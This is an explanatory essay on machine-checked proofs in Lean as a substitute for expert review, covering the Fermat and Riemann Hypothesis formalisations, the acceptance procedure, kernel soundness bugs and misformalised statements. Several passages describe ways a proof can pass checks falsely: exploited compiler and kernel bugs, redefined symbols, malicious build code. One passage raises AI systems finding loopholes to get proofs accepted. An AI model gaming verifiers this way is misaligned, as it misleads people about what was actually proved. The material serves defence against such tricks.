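# Formal verification and automated checkers as substitutes for human experts

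## What a machine check establishes

Formal verification uses a computer program to check, by logic, that a piece of software or a mathematical proof meets a precisely written requirement. For decades, specialists applied it mostly to compilers, cryptographic software and the cores of operating systems. Interest widened once AI systems began to produce programs and proofs faster than anyone could read them. Experts can judge such output by working through it, but most people can't, and experts have limited time. With a machine check, a person writes, or at least reads, the requirements, and a program decides whether the output meets them.

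A machine check establishes whether something meets a precise requirement, called the specification. People who work on these tools disagree about whether machine checking removes the need for an expert or only moves the expert's work into getting the specification right.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

A person can check a proposed factorization by multiplying, without knowing how the factors were found or trusting whoever supplied them. Checking can also take far less work than finding the factors. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails twenty-two times before reaching the smaller one. If they are told the answer, 83 and 97, they need one multiplication to confirm the product and a little more work to confirm that both numbers are prime. The difference in work becomes enormous with primes of several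 hundred digits. A laptop can multiply them almost instantly, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

An answer can pass a machine check and still be useless if the request was incomplete. In the same example, if the request was for "two whole numbers whose product is 8,051", then 1 and 8,051 pass, because whoever made the request left out the word "prime".

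Fermat's Last Theorem is also much easier to state than to prove. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts that a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 wrong attempts in its first year, and that the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995 ran to 129 pages. Two months into the checking of his earlier version, a reviewer's question had exposed a gap that took another year to fix.

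In September 2026 Anthropic, an AI company, published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 13 million lines long, that its Claude models had written in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs so that a machine can check every step. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only line of the code people wrote was the statement of the goal. The ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof is called the de Bruijn factor. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, explains the term, and one commenter there reports factors of around 1,000 for some results about Turing machines. A human referee could not realistically check a proof expanded that much, but for a program that checks steps one by one, the extra length mostly means more computing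 time.

### Three kinds of checker

A test suite runs a program on a list of cases and reports which pass and which fail. Each case has an input and a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the result is right (often an expected value that a person wrote down). A pass means only that the oracle accepted the results on those inputs in that run. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all, so a suite tests only a sample. The great advantage of a suite is that someone with little training can often read the cases.

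A program verifier takes a program and a specification, commonly a precondition (what must be true of the input) and a postcondition (what must then be true of the output). It turns the program and specification into logical formulas and sends them to an automatic solver. The result is a pass, a failure (sometimes with an input that breaks the program), or no answer because the solver stopped without finding one. A pass means that every input satisfying the precondition, including inputs nobody thought to try, leads to an output satisfying the postcondition. However, *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a post by the software verification firm Galois, describes SMT solvers, a common kind of automatic solver, as limited to queries in a simple logical language. That limit also makes them predictable enough for Amazon Web Services to run them a billion times a day in the security controls of its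 storage service.

Proof assistants handle far more general statements but require far more work. They take a formal statement, the definitions it uses and a complete proof. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks each step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. A pass means that the statement follows from those definitions and from whatever axioms (assumptions taken without proof) the proof used. The statement can be about a program, so these tools can verify software too. *Lean*, a talk by Lean's creator (De Moura, 2026), describes an AI system that converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed the test suite and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

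A proof covers every case the specification covers, while a passing test suite covers only the cases somebody ran. The proof does not cover inputs that the specification's precondition excludes.

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which is checking that an output meets its specification, from validation, which is checking that the specification means what people intended.

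Suppose a compression program's specification requires only that decompressing a compressed file give back the original. A program that copies its input unchanged meets this requirement for every possible file, so a verifier will correctly pass it. The copy is no smaller than the original, but the specification doesn't mention size, and further verification would not reveal the omission.

A machine can do the verifying because both things it compares are formal. In validation, one of them is informal, such as a paragraph of English, a contract, or an idea in somebody's head. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) raised this as a logical objection to program verification: the requirement is informal and the program is formal, so some step between them must be informal. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers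 and Natarajan, 2009) quotes a 1979 reply by the computer scientist Maurer, who conceded the objection and divided the work accordingly: "A proof of correctness consists of two steps, one formal, the other informal". He added that neither step is valid without the other.

AI systems may help with the informal step of checking that a specification says what people want. In *Prediction*, an essay on the future of formal verification, Kleppmann (2025) imagines them translating specifications into ordinary language and back. He expects the translation to lose some subtleties but thinks the risk is manageable. Someone still has to read the translation and decide whether it matches what they wanted.

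### Four conditions for relying on a pass

Before a pass can take the place of an expert's judgement, four things have to hold.

1. The specification is faithful: it has the meaning intended. The manual for Lean attaches this condition to the double blue check marks that appear beside a proved theorem. They are meaningful if the reader believes that the formal statement matches its intended meaning and trusts the authors of the imported libraries to be honest. One way to fail is to write something vacuous, true only because its conditions can never hold. "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" has a perfectly valid proof, since there are no such primes, and it tells a reader nothing.

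2. The checker compared the output with that specification and not with some other one. This sounds too obvious to mention, but a folder can contain a handsome proof that no checker ever opened. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore include whether the code compiles without errors and whether the build process compiles the file with the main theorem at all. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program, a comparator, to confirm that the theorem at the end of the 13 million lines matches the statement in Mathlib, the community library on which most mathematics in Lean rests.

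3. The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts nothing false. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from a security firm, presents a very short bogus proof of the theorem, complete with blue check marks. It exploited a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a one-byte piece at an absurdly distant position, Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, while the compiled code returned the whole original string. Put together, the two results make a contradiction, and from a contradiction anything follows. The kernel itself was not at fault. The proof relied on an option that lets compiled code settle a question, which adds the compiler to the trusted base (everything that must be right for a pass to mean what it should). That addition shows up as an extra axiom when a user prints the list of axioms behind the theorem. A person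 who knew to print the list would have caught the trick, and a person who looked only for check marks would not. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and closed the remaining mismatch within five days.

4. The world matches the assumptions. Pure mathematics has almost nothing to fear here, because Fermat's theorem is about numbers and numbers don't wear out. A verified program runs on a real processor and receives inputs from people who may never have heard of its precondition. If it steers or doses or brakes something, the check also depends on an environment model, a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the program will act. De Millo and colleagues warned that a programmer who receives the message "VERIFIED" still doesn't know within what limits the program will work, or what happens beyond them.

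A non-expert can check some of these conditions more easily than others. Confirming that the right file compiled and that the axiom list is clean is mostly procedural, so a careful person can do it by following instructions. Judging faithfulness requires an understanding of the subject and the formal language, and judging the match with the world requires knowledge of the world. This division is visible even in celebrated cases. When the Lean and Mathlib communities vouched for a 17-million-line proof in November 2026, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports, they certified the statement as well as the proof.

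### Has the expertise gone, or moved?

On the hopeful view, a non-expert only needs to read a short specification. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), an essay by a Stanford researcher, gives this rule: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." A person has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but can ignore the hundreds of pages of argument, since checking a translation takes far less work than checking a proof.

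Kleppmann makes the same case for software. The verified operating system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of C code as of 2009, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, about 23 for each line of code. If AI systems write the proof, nobody needs to read it, because the checker rejects a proof with invented steps and the system has to try again. He expects that people could eventually stop looking at AI-written code, much as programmers stopped looking at the machine code that compilers produce.

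The other answer is that the expertise has moved into writing and reading the specification. Much of the case for this also comes from Kleppmann and Miranda. Kleppmann says that reading and writing formal specifications still takes expertise and careful thought. Miranda calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof, and accepts that the human must really understand the formalisation. A commenter on the Computational Complexity post says that unless you know Lean, you don't know what you have formalised. The commenter argues that a slip in an ordinary program may leave a tolerable bug, whereas contradictory or incorrect definitions make everything wrong.

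A short statement can also rest on long definitions. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem takes only whole numbers, addition and powers. A one-line theorem about perfectoid spaces, a modern geometric notion, depends on definitions that took three mathematicians a substantial project to formalize in Lean.

So the disagreement is mostly about how long specifications are and who can read them, which varies with the case. Fermat's Last Theorem is among the most favourable cases because its statement is short and easy to read. De Millo and colleagues give an example near the other extreme, the payroll of the French national railway, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They observed that specifications for real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves and change daily or even hourly. Somebody who can't follow the payroll program gains little from an equally long document in logic.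 Experiments on readers are needed to find out how well untrained people cope with short specifications.

### Proofs that nobody reads

The dispute is older than the AI systems that revived it. De Millo and colleagues began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. They described a proof as a message that its author explains to colleagues at a blackboard, circulates as a draft and sends to referees. Readers restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. On their account, this process builds confidence in the theorem and exposes errors. In 1879 Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture (that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours), and it stood for eleven years until Heawood found the flaw.

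"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that people can't come to trust a machine verification gradually, as mathematicians come to trust a proof by discussing it with each other. Machine verifications are long, shallow and unreadable, the paper says, and nobody is eager to show one to a friend, so people either believe them "as a pure act of faith" or don't believe them at all. The paper imagines a programmer who feeds 300 lines into an automatic verifier and comes back to a 20,000-line verification. It predicts that for any real program the verdict would never be "VERIFIED".

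They also objected that a check has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins, and that in practice people revise each to fit the other. This objection has held up better than the prediction. An AI system that writes both can build the same misunderstanding into each, and the check will then pass.

The standard reply is that nobody needs to read the proof. Maurer compared this in 1979 to trusting a compiler without reading the object code it produces. A proof assistant has an even smaller part that needs to be trusted. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that must be trusted and everything else, including code from language models, as "untrusted search". It doesn't matter how a proof came about if a small, well-examined program has checked each step. A user can also export the proof and run a different checker on it, as Anthropic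 did with two external checkers for Fermat. The bogus proof from Trail of Bits doesn't refute this reply, but it shows that the kernel is enough on its own only when the proof brings in no extra axioms.

The prediction has not held up. By 2009 Asperti and colleagues could point to verified optimising compilers, verified parts of operating systems and a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had tried to prove and got wrong. They also disputed the idea that a good theorem should have a proof people can enjoy. They note that in any given logical system, the length of a statement sets no upper bound on the length of its shortest proof (more exactly, in systems rich enough for ordinary mathematics, no such bound can be computed). Some simple, true statements may have only extremely long proofs, and refusing machine help would mean giving those theorems up.

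Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that it made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, contrasting sensible engineers who ignore verification with the most naive believers in it. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that the charge in his title came up when an editor chose the paper for a collection of classics. The kernel reply does not weaken the paper's observation that readers get more from a proof than a verdict on its correctness. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician interviewed in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, says that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but that somebody still has to judge whether a theorem is interesting.

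People also still do some reading, though much less than before, and they read different things. After Anthropic released its Fermat proof, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, checked it for cheating. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how he compiled the code himself, ran the standard checking tool and had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 of the 13.4 million lines, and Buzzard inspected those. They defined a harmless convenience, and he judged a hidden trick extremely unlikely. Buzzard helps to maintain Mathlib, though, and already knew what kind of line could hide a trick.

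## Accepting a computer-checked mathematical proof

When Buzzard compiled the Fermat proof, ran a checking tool on it and looked through the unusual lines, he followed parts of a procedure that Lean's developers and users have written down. Each step guards against a particular kind of failure, and how Lean handles a proof explains why each is needed.

### How Lean checks a proof

Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a number n as even if there is a number k with n = k + k. Then they state the theorem that for all numbers a and b, if a and b are even, then a + b is even.

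In Lean, a finished proof is an object called a proof term. For the theorem that a + b is even whenever a and b are even, the proof term is a function. It takes evidence that a is even (a number k, with a proof that a = k + k) and evidence that b is even (a number m, with a proof that b = m + m). It returns evidence that a + b is even (the number k + m, with a proof that a + b = (k + m) + (k + m)).

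The kernel checks this function's type without running it on actual numbers. Every object in Lean has a type, which describes what kind of thing it is. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel works out the type of the proof term by fixed rules and compares it with the theorem. If the author had returned k × m instead of k + m, the function would also have needed a proof that a + b = (k × m) + (k × m). No such proof exists for all even numbers, so the kernel would reject whatever the author put in its place. An ordinary compiler does much the same when it rejects a program that divides a number by a word.

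People rarely write proof terms by hand. They write short commands called tactics, which tell Lean, for example, to simplify an expression or argue by cases. *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, describes how a large, extensible part of Lean called the elaborator translates what the author wrote into a proof term, which the small kernel then checks. If a tactic contains a mistake, or the AI system that chose it made one, the kernel normally rejects the resulting term.

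But the elaborator also translates the theorem. An author who changes what the plus sign means can display a familiar statement while the kernel checks a different one. Much of the acceptance procedure exists because of this.

### The acceptance procedure

The Lean reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, whose authors may make mistakes but aren't trying to get around Lean's checks, from malicious ones. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. That seems to me the right default, whatever one thinks of the AI system, because a system trained to get proofs accepted may find a loophole that no person intended. So someone who receives a proof from an AI system should go through the whole procedure.

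A person checking a Lean proof starts by building the code. The proof should come as a repository, a folder that also records which versions of Lean and Mathlib it needs. The Lean community guidelines explain that both change so often that a single file may compile on its author's computer and fail on anyone else's. If the build finishes without errors or warnings, the kernel has accepted the theorems in the compiled files. This catches unfinished arguments and accidental bugs in tactics.

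A missing proof of an earlier result can still go unnoticed. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a proof and fill the gap later. Until they do, Lean treats the unproved claim as an axiom, and any later theorem that relies on it gets the usual blue check marks.

The next step is therefore to list the axioms. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, shows every axiom on which the theorem depends, including those it picks up through other theorems. An ordinary proof uses at most three:

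- `propext`, which makes two statements equal if each implies the other
- `Classical.choice`, which picks an element from any collection that has one
- `Quot.sound`, which lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same object

Any other entry on the list needs an explanation. `sorryAx` means that a proof is missing somewhere in the chain. An unfamiliar name usually means that the author assumed something extra, possibly the theorem itself.

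A Lean project can also contain programs that run during the build, and such a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it. lean4checker catches the simpler tricks of this kind by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. But building a stranger's project means running their code, and if that code takes over the computer, anything the computer displays, including lean4checker's results, is worth little as evidence.

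The manual recommends a program called comparator for the last steps. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, called the challenge, and leaves the proof blank. Comparator builds the submitted project inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data. The data cannot run, so any malicious code stays in the sandbox. Comparator then checks that the proved theorem is the one in the challenge and passes the exported proof to Lean's kernel, independent checkers, or both. Other developers wrote one of these checkers, nanoda, from scratch in a different programming language, Rust.

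The comparison catches redefined symbols. The Lean community guidelines warn that an author can override the natural numbers, or the operations on them, and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. An author can also give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis" to an unrelated statement. The independent checkers catch bugs that affect one kernel and not another.

The manual reserves comparator for high-risk cases and gives three examples: marketplaces for proofs, competitions with large prizes, and unaligned AI.

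### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. A proof would settle much about how the prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. There was no conventional paper for a referee to read. There wasn't really an author to question either, since Alpöge wrote, as quoted by Mint, that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". In an earlier case, people tried to check the proof before a machine did. Thomas Hales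 and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. Twelve referees spent four years reading it and would say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project to check it by machine, which Xataka dates from 2003 to 2014.

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean". Xataka summarizes them as whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers each question in turn.

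The first criterion was the easiest to meet, because the formal statement already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the zeta function and the hypothesis were added to Mathlib. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formalization, and neither Alpöge nor Claude helped write the statement. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's definition is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so the second condition excludes exactly −2, −4, −6 and so on. The third excludes the point where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but has a value in Lean, which requires functions to have a value everywhere.

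For the second criterion, dozens of people reported compiling the code without errors and obtaining the same exported proof. For the third, community members wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and two separate tools, comparator and the compare mode of the con-leche checker, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. For the fourth, volunteers ran the export through Lean's official kernel and several others.

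Two mathematicians published detailed checks of their own. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted most of his results at MIT by the evening of the announcement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, started again from Alpöge's archive on servers at the University of Waterloo and finished a day later. Both covered five theorems, including the version of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. A "declaration" in the table is one item in the exported proof, such as a definition or theorem.

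| Check | Sutherland, 20 November | Rubinstein, 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Compile every file | 175,187 files, no errors | 175,187 files, no errors |
| List the axioms | only the three standard ones | only the three standard ones |
| Replay through Lean's kernel | accepted all 175,187 | accepted all 175,187 |
| nanoda | accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | accepted 1,484,729 declarations |
| con-leche | accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | not among his four checks |
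| lean4lean | accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second try | not among his four checks |
| Match the challenge file | all five theorems (con-leche) | not among his four checks |

Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files in the build with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical. Without this check, someone could have changed the library's definition of the zeta function while leaving the one-line statement intact. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a Japanese news summary, he also checked whether the new theorem could be used to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

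Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so the company's AI system helped check a proof that it had helped find. I don't think this matters much here, because the verdicts come from the checkers and both men published what others need to repeat the runs without Claude. It would matter more if people had only an AI system's summary of the results.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with six kernels, and all six accepted it after five hours. His cluster didn't allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with the sandbox gave the same result. The rewrite follows the original argument, so it isn't independent mathematical evidence, but it makes it less likely that the first proof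 passed the checks because of some accident of its size.

Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being wrong was "approximately zero", Xataka reports. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on its website on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Under the prize rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. They have only begun to work out a readable version.

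### Where the trusted base can fail

Lean's `axiom` command lets an author add any assumption, including a false one, and the kernel will then accept whatever correctly follows from it. Any added assumption is immediately visible in the list of axioms the proof depends on.

A subtler problem is that authors use compiled code for calculations that are too slow for the kernel, which then accepts the answer without checking it. The bogus Fermat proof from Trail of Bits relied on a defect in compiled code that has since been patched, and this reliance was visible in the axiom list. Since version 4.29, every such calculation has its own entry on the list. Independent checkers can't check these steps because they have no access to Lean's compiler, so a proof meant for the strictest procedure can't use compiled code. The axiom list for Alpöge's proof has no such entry.

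A kernel bug is worse, because the axiom list can still look clean. Lean had several in the summer of 2026. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. Comparator checks the export outside that process, so it was unaffected.

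The next bug did get past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open question about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers pushed a fix within an hour. These dates come from the developers' own account, extracts of which skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

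Nanoda didn't have that bug. But according to the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2, Kumar wrote a proof that exploited both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda that its developers had only just fixed. Anyone with a slightly old copy of nanoda could have seen two independent checkers accept the same false theorem.

The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.0, from August, list five fixes for definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could affect someone using comparator with Lean's kernel alone. Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof with version 4.33.1, which came after these fixes.

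Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that independent checkers help because different people, working in different programming languages, are unlikely to make the same mistake. This is a good argument about accidental errors, but it is weaker against an author who searches for a separate bug in each checker, as Kumar showed. Each added checker makes that search harder. AI systems are already helping people find such bugs, so I would want up-to-date versions of several checkers to accept a surprising theorem from an AI system before I accepted it.

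Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities give this as their answer to the worry that Lean's logic might be flawed. The guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is free of contradictions, which few mathematicians worry about. More practically, it also assumes that some program correctly checked the proof of the checker's own correctness, and that the compiler and hardware carry out the checker's source code as written.

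Lean's manual lists things that the user still has to trust even with all of these in place. The sandbox must be secure, comparator must pass the right data to the right program, and no combination of bugs may lead every checker to accept the same invalid proof. The statement in the challenge file must also be correct, and adding more checkers doesn't help with that.

### Checked and unchecked proofs from one AI model

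On 6 October 2026, six weeks before the Riemann announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, in 372 families of related results, from a model it had not released. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results came with machine-checked Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which takes the figure from OpenAI's repository. OpenAI warned that some of the other results might contain errors.

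OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three dealt with Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, a subject in which a non-expert is unlikely to notice a wrong sign. If the paper with the faulty argument had been formalized in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the first step that didn't follow, with no need for expertise in the subject. If the two dependent papers had also been in Lean and had built on the first, any proof missing from the first would have shown up in the axiom lists of both.

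OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and an updated citation.

All three withdrawn manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI*, a commentator's newsletter (thezvi, 2026). It is unclear how many of the fourteen revised manuscripts had been formalised. This matters because a repaired proof in a formalised manuscript would mean that the written argument had differed from the Lean proof, and that readers had been relying on a check of something other than the argument they read.

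The three withdrawals are only weak evidence that formalisation made the checked manuscripts more reliable, because all three trace back to a single sign error. Even if formalisation made no difference and errors fell evenly across the results, one error would probably have fallen among the 58% that were unformalised.

The choice of which results to formalise was also not random. Results in areas that Mathlib already covers are easier to put into Lean, and they may also be easier to get right. People may also have checked one group more closely than the other. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, and an auditor with limited time would sensibly start with the proofs that no machine had checked.

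The better reason to trust the formalised results is how the kernel works, provided that someone other than OpenAI confirms the statements and repeats the checks. According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland expected most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones, and was concerned about the part without Lean proofs. Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and, Infobae reports, found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

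### What a non-expert can do alone

For the Riemann proof, someone who has never written Lean could repeat the central check by following Sutherland's instructions. They would install Lean and download two files, the exported proof (about 62 gigabytes once unpacked) and a much smaller file with the challenge. They would then confirm that each file's digital fingerprint matches the published one and run a single command. The check needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, far more than most laptops have. Con-leche needs about half as much and took under four minutes on Sutherland's 64 threads.

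Anyone can supply the large file, because the checkers examine all of it. The small file has to come from a source the person trusts, because everything else is compared with the statements in it. In this case, its fingerprint also matched that of a copy published by another group.

The person could also look for extra names on the axiom list, although deciding whether one is harmless takes training.

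Interpreting a result that is neither a pass nor a failure takes somebody who knows Lean. In Sutherland's runs, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 both declined the Riemann proof because they were too old to support one kind of definition in it. A newer con-leche accepted the proof. Five files hit lean4lean's default step limit and passed when he raised it. A newcomer could easily have mistaken any of these messages for a rejection, or learned that they were harmless and then dismissed a real rejection the next time. Somebody also has to follow reports of kernel bugs and know which versions are safe to use.

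An expert's most important job is the challenge file. Mathlib's maintainers had already done that work for the Riemann Hypothesis. When a theorem isn't in Mathlib, the Lean community guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. New results from AI systems will usually need this check. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had posed some of its problems itself. Nobody could have added the statements of such problems to Mathlib beforehand.

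## Checking that a formal theorem says what was meant

When a theorem isn't already in Mathlib, someone has to translate it from ordinary language into Lean, and a very small mistake in the translation can result in a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

### Two correct proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose the claim is that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* include a bad translation of it, which looks roughly like this:

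```
theorem odd_of_prime
    (n : ℕ)
    (prime : n.Prime)
    (four : n = 4) :
    Odd n := by
  subst four
  norm_num at prime
```

The first line names the theorem, and the second introduces a natural number n. The third and fourth assume that n is prime and that n equals 4. The fifth states the conclusion, that n is odd. The last two lines are the proof. `subst four` replaces n with 4 everywhere, so the assumption that n is prime becomes "4 is prime". `norm_num` shows by arithmetic that this is false, and the contradiction completes the proof.

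The theorem is vacuous, because no number meets both assumptions. The build still succeeds and the axiom list is clean. A faithful version would have `2 < n` in place of `n = 4`. Most people would spot the problem here, but they might miss it if it took a page of algebra to show that the assumptions contradict each other.

The next theorem has no contradictory assumptions:

```
theorem zero_reciprocal :
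    ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 :=
  ⟨0, div_zero 1⟩
```

The second line is the claim that some real number x has a reciprocal equal to 0, which is false in ordinary mathematics. The third line proves it using the number 0 and `div_zero`, Mathlib's lemma that anything divided by 0 is 0. Division in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib's developers chose 0 for division by 0, which mathematicians leave undefined. This doesn't make Lean inconsistent, because `/` stands for a slightly different operation from the one people learn at school.

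Subtraction has a similar trap. The natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean gives 2 − 3 the value 0. This makes "if a − b = 0, then a = b" false for natural numbers in Lean, with a = 2 and b = 3 as a counterexample. An author can avoid this by using the integers.

A definition can hide such a default value. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give the example of a textbook that defines a number as the smallest n for which some equation has no solution, then states a simple identity about it. If the equation has a solution for every n, the textbook's number doesn't exist. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element returns 0 for an empty set, so Lean accepts a proof of the identity for 0 without warning.

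### How statements go wrong

An extra assumption makes a theorem easier to prove, and contradictory assumptions make it trivial. A missing assumption makes the theorem stronger than intended, and often false. The formal conclusion can also omit part of the intended one. A wrong definition or a forgotten edge case, such as n = 0, can make the theorem either weaker or stronger than intended.

Once a proof is finished, the most worrying errors are those that make the formal statement easier to prove than the intended theorem. If the statement is false, nobody can prove it, and the failure will probably lead someone to recheck it. If it is too weak, the proof can still succeed, so no failure prompts anyone to recheck the statement.

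Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found errors of all these types in five sets of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. One problem involved the smallest period of a sequence, and its formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period. In Lean, 0 counts as a period because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so the assumptions contradicted each other. Another problem asked for an inequality and the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version left out the equality cases. In a third, the English version swapped two variables in the general solution of an equation, so a faithful translation would also have been wrong.

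An example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues also shows how easy it is to misjudge an error. A linear algebra exercise assumes that a space V is finite-dimensional, and the Lean version omits this assumption. They say the theorem needs it, but the theorem holds for every vector space given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The Lean statement differs from the exercise, but it is a true and more general theorem.

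In late 2025 Boris Alexeev gave a Lean statement of Erdős Problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, and Aristotle proved it. The statement came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind hosts. According to the paper that describes the collection, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the statement contained an unintended extra assumption, but this error did no harm because the proof didn't use the assumption.

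The version Aristotle proved was still easier than one that Erdős and three colleagues had posed in 1996. The problem asks whether every large enough number is a sum of powers of certain bases, without using the same power of a base twice. Aristotle's version allows the zeroth power, which is 1, and the 1996 version doesn't. Erdős's later wording leaves it unclear which he meant. So a headline saying that an AI system had solved the problem was true only of the easier version.

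### Errors in published collections

miniF2F is a set of 488 competition problems that developers have used for years to compare AI provers. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, compared the English and Lean versions and found discrepancies in more than half of the problems. They corrected over 300 Lean statements, and 16 problems had been impossible to prove as written.

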